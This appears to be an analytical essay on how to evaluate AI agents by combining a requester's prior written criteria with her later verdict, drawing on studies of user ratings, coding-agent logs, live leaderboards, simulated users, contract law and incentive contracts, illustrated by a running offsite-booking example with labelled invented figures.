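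Asking the requester twice won't reveal a mistake she repeats. If Ruth's map keeps showing her the wrong lodge, she will reject the right one every time, and her consistency will suggest that q is 1. To measure such errors, an evaluator needs some correct labels. Lee and colleagues get theirs from people, because they are correcting a language model. In one of their examples, estimating accuracy to within about 5 points either way takes about 200 labels. When the requester is the judge being corrected, somebody has to decide whose labels to trust over hers.

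### Should experts overrule requesters?

An expert is an obvious candidate to overrule the requester. Ruth wants a booking that won't lose her deposit, and a lawyer can tell better than she can whether this contract protects it. A lawyer who overruled her acceptance would be applying Ruth's own standard more accurately than she did. If evaluators never allow this, they will reward agents for specialist work that only looks good to people who can't check it. Sakai's owners also came to agree with the outsiders on nearly half of the disputed pages, so even when the subject is simple, deferring to the requester's first answer can mean accepting a judgment they would later change.

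But the owners also stood by their verdicts on 116 of the 218 pages, even though they had some reason to defer to the outsiders. If Sakai and colleagues had let two outsiders outvote the owner, the outsiders would have been wrong more often than right, judging by the owners' second look. Asking the owners to look again corrected the 102 apparent mistakes without imposing the other 116 changes.

Knowing a lot about the requester doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge had access to details from people's lives and past conversations, but predicted only 59.6% of their clear preferences. It also favoured personalised answers much more often than they did. If those preferences were right about 85% of the time, a judge who knew exactly what people wanted would have matched about 85% of them, so users' random mistakes can't explain most of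 the judge's errors. A human expert might do better, but could equally prefer the kind of work that experts like.

I think experts should be able to overrule requesters about whether the work does what they want, but not usually about what they should want. But a single verdict often mixes the two. If Ruth accepts the contract because she missed the clause, the lawyer's label is better than hers. If the lawyer explains the clause and she still accepts, perhaps because the lodge is cheap and she can afford to lose the deposit, marking the booking as a failure would replace her judgment of the risk with the lawyer's. Her acceptance should carry less weight if the lodge has no fire exits, because seven other people would sleep there too.

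## What does it cost to ask real requesters, and how far can their verdicts be stretched?

Asking requesters for a verdict takes up their time, and asking them to look again, as Sakai and colleagues did, takes more of it. Writing a specification also takes time, but most of the work comes before the first output arrives.

Let C be the cost of writing the specification, c the cost of checking one output against it, and v the cost of one verdict from the requester. Judging n outputs costs C + cn with the specification and vn with verdicts, so the specification is cheaper once

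n > C / (v − c).

If a check costs as much as a verdict, the specification never pays for itself.

Suppose, using invented figures, that three people each spend four hours writing criteria at $50 an hour, so the specification costs C = $600 to write. A language model then checks each output against it for $1. The requester needs six minutes per output, which costs $5 at the same wage. The specification is cheaper when there are more than 600/(5 − 1) = 150 outputs.

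| Outputs judged for one request | Cost with a specification | Cost with verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $601 | $5 |
| 150 | $750 | $750 |
| 531 | $1,131 | $2,655 |

Koc and colleagues had to grade 531 runs of a single restaurant request, well past the break-even point. Ruth needs only one offsite, so spending $600 on criteria for it wouldn't be worthwhile.

The formula counts outputs for one request. A company whose customers make 1,000 different requests, once each, would need 1,000 specifications. At these prices, it would pay $601,000 to judge the work by specification, compared with $5,000 for verdicts. This probably helps explain why benchmarks run many agents on a small set of tasks, while companies with many customers ask them for star or thumbs-up/thumbs-down ratings.

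Neither price is constant. A specification that depends on live web pages needs repairs, and spending another $300 on them would raise the break-even point to 225 outputs. Verdicts cost more as the same person gives more of them. Ruth might gladly look at one booking, but by the tenth she would want to be paid, and she would be judging venues she didn't intend to visit. A star rating takes only seconds, but most people don't give one.

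### One session in twenty

In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from people using OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for their own work. Whenever the agent stopped after carrying out a command, the chat window showed a prompt to rate the agent's performance from one to five stars. If a user rated several of these work segments in a session, the researchers averaged the ratings, so a session that began badly and ended well got a middling score.

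About 15,000 people held more than 36,000 sessions. They rated 1,747 of them, or about 5%, and the mean rating was 4.07 stars. Nearly 1,000 people rated at least one session, and 12.75% of them rated more than one, so roughly 125 people gave about half of the ratings.

People who responded tended to send more messages. If one rated and one unrated session were picked at random, the rated one would have more user messages about two-thirds of the time. The differences were small on the 14 other features Chen and colleagues compared, including the user's mood, the type of task, signs that the agent had misunderstood, and whether it sent finished code to a shared repository.

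### Predicting the missing ratings

Their method, PULSE, tries to get more out of the few ratings by predicting the rest. They train a model to predict a session's rating from the 15 features, then apply it to rated and unrated sessions alike. The estimate of satisfaction for one version of the agent is

mean actual rating + λ × (mean prediction for unrated sessions − mean prediction for rated sessions).

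Suppose 150 people rate a version and give it 4.10 stars on average. The model predicts an average of 4.05 for those sessions and 3.95 for 3,000 unrated ones, so the unrated sessions look 0.10 stars worse. With λ at 0.5, the estimate falls by half that difference, from 4.10 to 4.05. The data determine λ, which is close to zero when the predictions are poor. A model that always predicts one star too low doesn't bias the estimate, because the error lowers both predicted averages equally and cancels out.

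Chen and colleagues ran four comparisons, randomly assigning each new conversation to one of two versions. One compared Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Using ratings alone, they estimated that the newer model had an advantage of 3.9 percentage points (95% interval −4.0 to 11.8). Using PULSE, they estimated 5.0 points (2.0 to 8.1). Across the four comparisons, PULSE narrowed the intervals by nearly 40% on average, with reductions ranging from 6% to 69%.

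That result is surprisingly good given the predictions available. How much the method can help depends on r, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings. When unrated sessions far outnumber rated ones, the best λ shrinks the interval to √(1 − r²) of its original width.

| Correlation between predicted and actual ratings | Narrowing of the interval | Ratings that 100 real ones are worth |
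|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 4% | 109 |
| 0.60 | 20% | 156 |
| 0.80 | 40% | 278 |
| 0.95 | 69% | 1,026 |

The best model reached a correlation of 0.29 on sessions held out of training, so by this formula it should have narrowed the intervals by about 4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the variation between tests to how well the model explains the sessions in each one. But a correlation of 0.95 would mean predicting people's star ratings almost perfectly. Models fit the sessions they learned from much better than new ones, so if this model was predicting ratings it had already seen, the reported intervals are too narrow. The method is sound, and a better predictor could greatly reduce the number of ratings needed, but the safer estimate here is that 100 ratings give the precision of 109.

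Detecting a realistic difference between two agents therefore takes many sessions. In the Claude comparison, about 150 ratings per model gave an interval 15.8 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference, an evaluator needs roughly 16 × (35/5)² = 784 ratings per version. At a 5% response rate, that is 784/0.05 = 15,680 sessions per version, or about 31,000 in all. The whole OpenHands deployment would barely cover one such comparison. Using predictions that correlate with the ratings at 0.29 would cut the requirement to about 14,400 sessions per version, and a correlation of 0.8 would cut it to about 5,600.

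### What silence can hide

PULSE assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same distribution. The comparison of features lends this some support, but the two groups could have similar features and still differ in satisfaction. For example, the users who left no rating might be the ones who gave up in disgust.

Suppose satisfied users rate 6% of their sessions and dissatisfied users 3%.

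| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent B, if its unhappy users leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that satisfied the user | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Satisfied users who rate | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Dissatisfied users who rate | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Ratings that are favourable | 82% | 75% | 90% |

Both agents look better than they are, but A stays ahead as long as people respond to the two agents in the same way. If B's unhappy users close the window before rating it, B scores higher than A. Random assignment can't prevent this because it only balances who starts a session, not who rates one.

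Something similar may have happened with GPT-5. In another comparison, GPT-5 scored about 7 points below Claude Sonnet 4 on PULSE. Rated sessions with GPT-5 contained about 30% fewer user messages, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that people gave up sooner. Since shorter conversations are less likely to be rated, the real deficit could be larger. The same sessions showed fewer misunderstandings (18% against 28%), even though people liked them less. A language model identified misunderstandings from the users' messages, so it could not detect one if the user left without complaining.

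An evaluator could estimate the size of this problem by paying users from 200 randomly chosen sessions for their ratings and comparing these with the voluntary ones. At the illustrative price of $5 a verdict, that would cost $1,000.

### Ratings and benchmark rankings

Chen and colleagues also compared the ratings with seven benchmarks, matching each benchmark to rated sessions on similar tasks. People tended to prefer Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the kinds of task where its benchmark score had improved, with a correlation of 0.66. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, the correlation was −0.18. GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks, but people preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task. On writing programs from scratch, GPT-5 scored 19.0 points higher on the benchmark but 17.9 lower in the ratings.

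With only seven pairs of figures, neither correlation is statistically significant. A kind of task could have as few as 35 ratings, giving a margin of error of at least 16 points either way, so most of the task-by-task preferences could be chance. The overall result is more reliable: GPT-5 won most of the benchmarks, but its users were less satisfied across all tasks. Most of these benchmarks give the agent a complete instruction and leave it to work alone, so being easy to work with doesn't raise its score.

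### Verdicts that nobody asked for

Developers judge an agent's work without being asked when they correct the agent, interrupt it or throw away its code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public code repositories. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that logs their conversations with agents and tracks whether a person or an agent wrote each line they commit (save into the project's history).

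In the sessions that used Claude Code, people interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, while the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. A language model identified the pushback, which covers corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. Pushback is plentiful and easy to collect, but it isn't always the agent's fault, since a correction can supply a requirement that the developer had forgotten to mention. Prompts about the look and behaviour of web pages drew pushback 74% of the time, but prompts about debugging version-control records drew just as much, so the web-page figure doesn't clearly support Boehm's "I'll know it when I see it".

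Another signal is how much of the agents' code people keep. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit, the agents rewrote about 8% themselves, and people discarded about 30%. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand and found nothing like the deleted code in the commit in 92 cases, so the software mostly identifies discarded code correctly. The survival rate was 44.3% in the data released in April 2026. It had risen by September, but the number of repositories had more than tripled and the mix of agents had changed, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

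A discarded line may also have been what the developer asked for. One developer told an agent to hide a command in a program and then decided to remove the command, which made the code for hiding it useless. Baumann and colleagues call such developers mind changers. Such developers ran 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0% of the other sessions, so they probably don't explain most of the discarded code. However, people with a stable goal can also change their minds about details.

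Acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. When the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, people kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. The agents may have served these people better, or the people may have looked less closely. The second explanation is plausible because an automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in commits that agents wrote almost alone, compared with 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in commits that people wrote themselves. But the projects also differ, and people may hand over whole programs when security matters little.

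The OpenHands ratings provide a rough check on signals like these. Satisfaction correlated at only 0.10 with whether the agent committed code and 0.12 with whether it sent code to the shared repository, so keeping the code is evidently not the same as being happy with the agent.

The worst sessions may be missing from the data, because a developer who abandons everything the agent produced makes no commit, and without a commit Entire's log never reaches the public repository. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if missing, abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and scored zero, the true average would be 65.9. At 30%, it would be 51.2, but nobody knows the real share. The recorded developers are also early adopters who publish their work, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

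### Live comparisons

When an evaluator only wants to know which agent is better, requesters can compare agents while doing their own work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed programmers two code suggestions from different models in their editors. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions and collected just over 11,000 choices, about one for every 400 suggestions. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the rankings differed from those of existing benchmarks. Choosing between two code suggestions takes a moment, but choosing between two finished bookings would mean running both agents and having Ruth read both confirmations. Her choice also wouldn't show whether she found either booking acceptable.

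Agent Arena avoids this by giving each person one agent. Arena (2026), the company that runs it, assigns a model at random to each session in which people ask for code, research, documents and other work. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks. When the leaderboard opened, it combined five signals:

- whether the user's last click on a task was approve or disapprove
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
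- whether the user accepted the agent's response to a correction
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Only the first three signals come from the requester. For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse sessions go with a given model than with the average model, and it averages the five results.

Random assignment makes the sessions comparable at the start, but the sessions may not be comparable when a measure counts only some of them, such as the share of mistakes an agent fixes after the user objects. Suppose agent A makes 10 mistakes in 100 tasks, all on hard work, and fixes 5 of them when the user objects. Agent B makes the same 10 mistakes and fixes 5, but also makes 20 mistakes on easy work and fixes 18. B looks more responsive because it fixed 77% of its mistakes and A fixed 50%, yet B's users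 had 30 mistakes to complain about and 7 left at the end, while A's users had 10 and 5.

Scores on a live leaderboard also depend on definitions that the requesters didn't write. Arena revised its definitions on 18 November 2026. People's clicks and messages hadn't changed, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that many models' scores shifted after a new definition.

Arena has also trained a model to vote in people's place on its single-answer leaderboards, so that new AI models can get a score within an hour of release. It trained the voting model on votes cast up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on more than 40 models released later. The correlation between the automatic and human rankings exceeded 0.98. When two models were more than 10 points apart on Arena's scale, the automatic votes picked the right one over 90% of the time. When the gap was below 5 points, neither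 the automatic nor the human votes could separate the models.

This stretches verdicts much further than PULSE does, because a new model's first score includes no human votes on its answers, while PULSE always has some real ratings of each version to correct the predictions. The high correlation suggests that Arena can usually rank new models without such votes, at least while the models resemble older ones. But Arena says human preferences change, so it still needs recent votes. Its automatic voter can reduce the number of people it asks but can't replace them permanently.

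### Replaying a recorded requester

An evaluator who has recorded one person's session can't run other agents on the same work just by resending the old messages, because "Undo that commit" makes no sense to an agent that hasn't committed anything. To make such runs possible without asking the person again, *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds a simulated requester that can respond to things the original agent never did.

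They first have language models turn the recording into an intent model. This lists what the user wanted, the criteria by which the user accepted or rejected each result, and the circumstances that led the user to raise or drop a request. Someone might ask for a new test only after a feature works, for example. At the start of a replay, such a request is blocked. After each turn by the new agent, the simulator takes three steps:

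1. A language model compares the agent's work with the criteria and circumstances in the intent model.
2. The simulator updates each request. A blocked request may become open, and the simulated user may abandon one on which the agent is getting nowhere.
3. A language model chooses which open requests to express and writes a reply that imitates the real user's length, punctuation and formality.

Kim and colleagues score a replay by multiplying the share of goals the agent met by (real messages + 1)/(simulated messages + 1), counting messages after the opening request. An agent that met 80% of the goals but needed seven messages, when the real session took five, scores 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6. With three messages, it would score 1.2.

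A language model compared the simulator's replies with what real users had written at the same points in 89 recorded sessions. On a scale from 0 to 100, the simulator scored 53.2 for single replies and 44.9 for three replies in a row. SWE-Together, a rival that has the user's actual messages and decides when to send them, scored 51.3 and 40.4. The simulator's scores are not high, given that its intent model comes from the same session it is trying to reproduce.

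The more useful test is whether a simulator's results change when the agent's behaviour does. Kim and colleagues told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. The second agent should do better with a faithful simulator. With theirs, it won on 52 tasks, lost on 23 and tied on the rest, a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half. With the three rival simulators, its win rate was between 50.6% and 55.6%, which could be chance.

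But in 52.2% of the replays that Kim and colleagues examined, the simulated user asked for something the real user never requested, such as another run of the checks. Every extra message lowers an agent's score, which matters when rankings are close. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 met almost the same share of goals across 58 tasks (65.3% and 65.1%), and Opus ranked first with slightly fewer messages from the simulated users.

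The ranking of five models from these replays agreed well with Agent Arena's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for SWE-Together's published ranking. Five models form only ten pairs, so these values mean that the replays matched Agent Arena's order on nine pairs and SWE-Together matched it on eight. A difference of one pair is not much evidence that the intent model reflects real users better.

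### Sixteen people and their simulated selves

Kim and colleagues then asked 16 users of coding agents to supply one of their own sessions. Each participant predicted how three agents would rank, read replays of up to three turns with each agent's name hidden, and ranked them again. Fourteen of the 16 changed their ranking, and 10 changed their first choice.

There are only six ways to rank three agents, so even if people's second rankings had been random, about 13 of the 16 would have differed from the first, and about 11 would have had a new winner. The changes show that people couldn't predict which replay they would like, but not that the second ranking was better. The participants also ranked the agents after reading replays, not after working with them. To find out whether the replays help, researchers could have people use all three agents on their next few jobs and see which ranking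 held up.

The participants' accounts of what they learned are more encouraging. Twelve found that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough for their session. They could see the agents' work for themselves, so that conclusion depends less on the simulator getting every reply right. Thirteen agreed that the simulated user asked for things and reacted as they would. Participants marked 49% of the individual replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Three participants noticed their simulated user insisting on a point that they would have dropped.

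### What a simulation leaves out

Recording a session gives the requester's verdict the same cost structure as a specification. The evaluator pays once for the recording and a little for each replay. This saves money because the requester no longer takes part, but it also loses some of what she would have contributed.

Kim and colleagues assume that the user accepted anything they didn't object to, so their simulation treats someone who disliked a result but was too tired to argue as someone who liked it. The simulated user also reads every command the agent runs, while a real user may skim, and it never opens a file or tries out the program. All 89 sessions included at least one objection, so the tests don't cover people who object to nothing, whose silence is hardest to interpret.

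The simulated user also can't form new preferences. If a new agent adds comments to its code and the recorded user never reacted to comments, the simulated user doesn't respond to them. If the new agent finds an approach that would have given the real user a better idea, the simulated user keeps asking for the old one. Removing constructed preferences from the evaluation makes agents easier to compare, but it also means that an agent gets no credit for showing people something they hadn't thought of.

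Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) deliberately make the same trade in *PersonaCodeBench*, which gives each coding task a simulated user with particular needs, such as a shop owner who can't install software. The user reveals further demands as the work goes on, but the researchers fix those demands and the tests for them before any agent starts. The best agent completed the original task and met the added demands on 48 of 100 tasks. Wang and colleagues treat their measure as a proxy and say that human satisfaction needs separate validation.

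The model that plays the requester can bias the verdicts. Arena reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges pick their own responses 70% more often than people do. Kim and colleagues used an OpenAI model to play the users and then ranked five agents, two of which were other OpenAI models. Both finished behind the Claude models, so the simulated user may not have favoured them, but an evaluator could check by repeating the replays with another company's model as the user.

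A replay also depends on someone having understood the original verdict. Suppose an evaluator builds a simulated Ruth from the conversation in which she rejected the lodge as too far out. The intent model will probably contain a rule that the venue must be close to the office. That rule is reasonable if she was thinking of the two people with babies. But if she had looked up the wrong lodge on her map, the simulated Ruth will keep rejecting good venues in the hills for every agent the evaluator tries, even after the real Ruth has found the right lodge and accepted it.

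## How can a prior record and a later verdict be used together?

The simulated Ruth keeps rejecting lodges because the evaluator who built it had only her complaint. If Ruth had also written down what she wanted before the agent started, the evaluator could have noticed that her list didn't mention distance and asked her about it. Collecting both a prior record and a later verdict takes more work than collecting one, but an evaluator can use conflicts between them to find the cases that need checking.

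### Four combinations

A piece of work either meets the prior specification or doesn't, and the requester either accepts it or doesn't.

Work is probably good if it meets the specification and the requester accepts it. But it can still have a fault that neither label reflects, such as the deposit clause that only a lawyer would notice.

If the work meets the specification but the requester rejects it, all four explanations for Ruth's rejection remain possible. The evaluator should be able to find most false memories and plain mistakes by reading her message and list and rechecking the booking. The evaluator then has to ask her whether she had an unstated requirement or formed a preference when she saw the lodge.

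Work that fails the specification but pleases the requester is harder to interpret. The check may be wrong, Ruth may have stopped caring about the condition, or she may not have noticed the failure. She may also have told the agent something that overrides the specification, as the simulated requesters did when they asked Li and colleagues' agents for a draft. The evaluator can show her the failed condition and ask whether she still accepts the booking.

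If the work fails the specification and the requester rejects it, the labels agree, but the reasons may differ. Suppose the lodge is over budget at $6,040, and Ruth rejects it because it is too far out. If the developer fixes only the overspending, Ruth will still be unhappy. The evaluator should ask whether she would take the same lodge at $5,990.

Three evaluations have enough figures to fill in all four combinations, though none of the judges needed the work themselves. In METR's evaluation, maintainers reviewed code patches. For *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which tests agents on live software tools, annotators filled in 975 cards judging one model's runs. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that automatically compares the final database with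 the expected one. Each person then said whether the agent had succeeded.

| Out of every 100 results | Code patches | Software tools | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the check, person accepted | 23 | 50 | 43 |
| Passed the check, person rejected | 35 | 3 | 21 |
| Failed the check, person accepted | 0 (assumed) | 24 | 26 |
| Failed the check, person rejected | 42 | 24 | 11 |

(Two columns add up to 101 because of rounding.)

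Nearly all the conflicts in *DynamicMCPBench* are in the opposite direction from METR's. Annotators confirmed 94.9% of the automatic passes but would also have passed 230 of the 461 results that the check failed. The benchmark's check is strict on purpose, so its scores are best read as lower bounds.

In the customer-service study, the two labels were almost unrelated. People judged the agent successful in about 67% of the conversations that passed the check and 70.6% of those that failed. The labels matched in about 53% of conversations, and unrelated labels with the same pass rates would match in 55%. Some mismatches arise because company policy forbids some of the customers' requests. The agent is right to refuse these, so a refusal can pass the check while the customer reports that the task wasn't done. Zhou and colleagues probably count these cases as conflicts. The check also requires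 one exact final state, so it can fail an agent that solved the problem in another way.

Which conflict is more common evidently depends on how strict the specification is. Reporting only the overall agreement rate (65%, 74% and 53% in these three cases) hides whether a check is too lenient or too strict.

### Choosing a label for a purpose

Whether an agent followed its instructions depends on what it was told. Li and colleagues label each requirement by whether the requester raised it, whether the agent engaged with it and whether the result met it. In 59.9% of the runs that lost points, the agent failed to follow an instruction because it engaged with what the requester raised but got some of it wrong. In another 17.1%, the agent lost points only on requirements the requester had never raised, and in 11.2% it stopped because the requester had asked it to. An evaluator who used the fixed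 specification to measure obedience would therefore blame the agent unfairly in 28.3% of the runs that lost points.

The requester's verdict is the better label for whether the work was useful, provided she has seen what the agent did. Rewording the question she is asked is no substitute for showing her the evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues' panel rated conversations for satisfaction, respect, clarity, perceived helpfulness and willingness to return, and none of these ratings had a correlation stronger than 0.17 with whether the agent had succeeded.

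A training label has to reward behaviour the developer wants repeated. If Ruth rejects the lodge because two parents must get home at night, labelling the choice only as a failure might teach an agent to avoid the hills. The developer would rather teach it to ask whether everyone can stay overnight.

### Work that must satisfy the client

Courts have faced a similar choice since at least the 1870s, because some contracts make payment depend on the client's satisfaction. US courts can read such a clause in two ways. Under the personal standard, the client doesn't have to pay if she is honestly dissatisfied, however unreasonably. Under the reasonable-person standard, she has to pay if a reasonable person in her position would be satisfied. Section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, recommends the second reading whenever it is practicable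 to tell whether such a person would be satisfied.

Judge Posner's 1983 opinion in *Morin Building Products Company, Inc. v. Baystone Construction, Inc.* concerns a dispute over factory walls. General Motors hired Baystone to extend a car factory in Indiana, and Baystone hired Morin to put up aluminium walls. The contract called for an unpainted mill finish to match the existing walls, and gave General Motors' agent the final decision on "artistic effect". The finished walls looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. General Motors rejected them. Baystone then hired another firm to replace them and refused to pay Morin the remaining $23,000.

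Morin sued and won. The trial judge had told the jury to ask whether the owner, as a reasonable person, should have been satisfied, and the appeal court upheld that instruction. Posner reasons that courts read reasonableness into a contract to approximate what the parties would have agreed if they had foreseen the dispute. A supplier of pig iron would never have agreed to let the buyer reject it for having an ugly shape. But someone who commissions a portrait wants one that pleases her, and even a jury of connoisseurs can't tell her whether it does, so she may reject it if she is honestly dissatisfied.

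The factory wall was closer to the pig iron. The trade's definition of mill finish allows it to vary within a sheet, and General Motors could have specified painted siding if it wanted a uniform look. Morin would also have charged more if it had thought it was promising a perfect match. There was evidence that the replacement walls, which General Motors accepted, had the same striped look in the sun. Posner admits some of this is conjecture, and says the rejection would have stood if the parties had clearly meant to leave the matter to the owner's taste.

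Under the personal standard, the client must still act in good faith. *Foundational Principles of Contract Law* (Eisenberg, 2018) explains that a party must at least believe its conduct is proper, and that the law adds several objective tests. If Ruth loved the lodge but claimed to hate it because she had found somewhere cheaper, she would fail to meet even that minimum.

For agents, this suggests having an informed outside rater judge whether the lodge has eight usable bedrooms, and having Ruth judge whether it is dreary. The reasonable person in section 228 stands in the client's position, so the rater should know about the parents who have to get home. The comparison is limited because a court has to decide who bears the loss, while an evaluator can keep both labels.

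### Bonuses that depend on a judgment

Employers also combine fixed measures with later judgments. A fixed measure can reward the wrong behaviour. Sears, for example, paid its repair-shop mechanics according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary ones. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) analyses when a firm should pay by an objective measure, a subjective assessment, or both.

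In the model, a worker chooses an effort level a, the probability of making a contribution worth 1 to the firm. The firm and the worker can both see whether the worker contributed, but no court can verify this. There is also a second measure that a court can verify, which the worker meets with probability μa. The number μ averages 1 but varies from day to day, and the worker knows its value before choosing how hard to work. On a day when μ is high, the worker can do well on the second measure without contributing much.

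The firm promises a bonus b for a contribution and a bonus β for meeting the objective measure. If effort costs the worker γa², the worker's best choice is

a = (b + μβ) / (2γ).

With β alone, effort rises and falls with μ. The best β is 1/(1 + var μ), so it shrinks as μ varies more. With b alone, effort doesn't depend on μ, and b = 1 produces exactly the right amount.

The subjective bonus seems clearly better, except that nobody can make the firm pay it. Once the worker has contributed, the firm can save b by claiming that the work was poor. In a one-off job it always will, and a worker who expects this won't make any effort. The firm will keep its word only if the relationship is worth more than the bonus. Let V be the firm's profit per period while the worker trusts it, and r its discount rate per period. The condition is then

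V / r ≥ b.

In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, the ideal bonus of 1 gives the firm a profit of about 0.063 per period. At a discount rate of 5%, that profit stream is worth 0.063/0.05, or about 1.27, so the firm pays. At 10% it is worth only 0.63, so the firm cheats. A smaller bonus doesn't solve the problem, because it also reduces effort and therefore profit.

Adding an objective measure can weaken or strengthen the firm's reason to honour a subjective bonus. If the measure is nearly perfect, the firm can lose the worker's trust and still do well by paying on the measure alone. A poor measure that couldn't support a profitable contract by itself can still make the relationship more valuable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise. In the same example, at a discount rate of 9%, there is a range of poor measures for which neither bonus works alone but the two work together.

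Baker and colleagues use Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, as an example. Its workers got about half their pay from piece rates and half from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of qualities such as dependability and cooperation. This fits the model, but one example isn't enough to establish that combining piece rates with a bonus caused the company's success.

The company that sells an AI agent is in the worker's position. If it charges Ruth $50 only for bookings she approves, she can save $50 by rejecting a lodge she intends to use. She has a selfish reason to be honest only if the company would then stop serving her and its future help is worth more than $50 to her. An evaluator can remove the temptation by making sure her bill doesn't depend on her verdict.

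Requesters with nothing to gain from either verdict may still judge carelessly. METR paid its maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews as high quality, which rewarded careful reviewing without favoring either verdict.

Baker and colleagues also consider a supervisor who keeps the objective measure but adjusts the reward for it after learning how misleading it was that day. A requester does something similar when she excuses a booking for missing a condition that no longer matters.

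### A procedure in five steps

An evaluator could combine the two labels as follows:

1. Before the agent starts, the requester writes down what would make her accept or reject the result.
2. A script or an outside rater checks the finished work against this record. The requester doesn't see the outcome yet.
3. The requester inspects the work, including what the agent actually changed. She accepts or rejects it and lists her complaints.
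4. The evaluator shows her the original message, her record and the results of the check. She can correct her verdict, but the evaluator also keeps the first one. She marks each complaint that isn't in the record as "meant but unsaid", "new" or "unsure". For each failed condition, she says whether the check is right and whether she still cares.
5. A few days later, she judges a sample of the work again without seeing her earlier answers.

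The record should be concrete. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Their stated priorities revealed little about which concrete features they rewarded. Written comments were more informative, and people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings. "No more than half an hour from the office" is therefore probably a better entry for Ruth's record than "location is very important".

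Ruth could also choose between a few sample venues, since some people convey their preferences better through choices than through written instructions. People seldom know which method works better for them. When Ellis and Huang let participants delegate either to an agent that followed their written prompt or to one that had learned from their choices, participants picked the better agent about as often as they would have by chance. Ruth should write her instructions before she sees the samples, so that the samples don't supply her criteria.

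Writing the record can change what a requester asks for. Li and colleagues reran one model on the original, complete instructions and forced it to ask a question before acting. On tasks that change something on a website, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated requester answered with constraints that weren't in the instructions. Real requesters may also add conditions just because someone asked, and stating expectations can make people harder to please. The evaluator should therefore have some requesters skip the record and check whether their acceptance rate differs.

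The requester gives her verdict before rereading her record because she might otherwise grade the work by the list, as some of Wakeling and colleagues' searchers were tempted to do. If possible, she should also give her second verdict before the outcome is known, so that hindsight doesn't influence it.

### One hundred tasks

Suppose 100 requesters each delegate one task, and the agent receives both the request and the record. The figures here are invented. Because the agent has seen the record, it follows its instructions by meeting the conditions in the record. To test how agents cope with short requests, an evaluator would withhold the record and would have to track which of its conditions appeared in the request.

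The check passes 70 results and fails 30. Requesters accept 50 of the 70 and 12 of the 30, so the two labels conflict on 32 tasks. The fourth step sorts these conflicts on the assumption that one complaint decides each rejection.

| Check, first verdict and explanation | Tasks | Followed the instruction? | Did what the requester meant at t0? | Acceptable to the requester? | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
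| Passed, accepted | 50 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Passed, rejected: meant but unsaid | 8 | Yes | No | No | Case by case |
| Passed, rejected: new | 6 | Yes | Yes | No | Leave out |
| Passed, rejected: unsure | 2 | Yes | Unknown | No | Leave out |
| Passed, rejected by mistake | 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Failed, accepted: the check was wrong | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Success |
| Failed, accepted: condition no longer matters | 4 | No | No | Yes | Leave out |
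| Failed, accepted: requester missed the fault | 3 | No | No | No | Failure |
| Failed, rejected | 18 | No | No | No | Failure |

The agent followed its instruction on 75 tasks, did what the requester meant on 65 to 67, and produced acceptable work on 63. A single success rate would include only one of these numbers. The choice of number could also change how two agents rank, since a more literal agent might follow more instructions but satisfy fewer requesters.

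For training, the developer gets 59 clear successes and 21 clear failures. How to label the eight "meant but unsaid" cases depends on whether a competent assistant would have asked, much as a court asks what a reasonable person would have accepted. An agent probably deserves a failure for never checking whether eight people could stay overnight, but probably not for failing to guess Ruth's feelings about lecture-hall seating. Leaving out the other 12 tasks loses some information, but it avoids punishing an agent for a preference that didn't exist when it acted.

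The fifth step shows how far to trust the verdicts. Suppose the evaluator repeats 20 of the 68 tasks where the labels agreed and 20 of the 32 where they conflicted. Requesters give the same verdict on 18 of the first group and 13 of the second. The evaluator has oversampled the conflicts, so the rate for all 100 tasks is

0.68 × 18/20 + 0.32 × 13/20 = 0.82.

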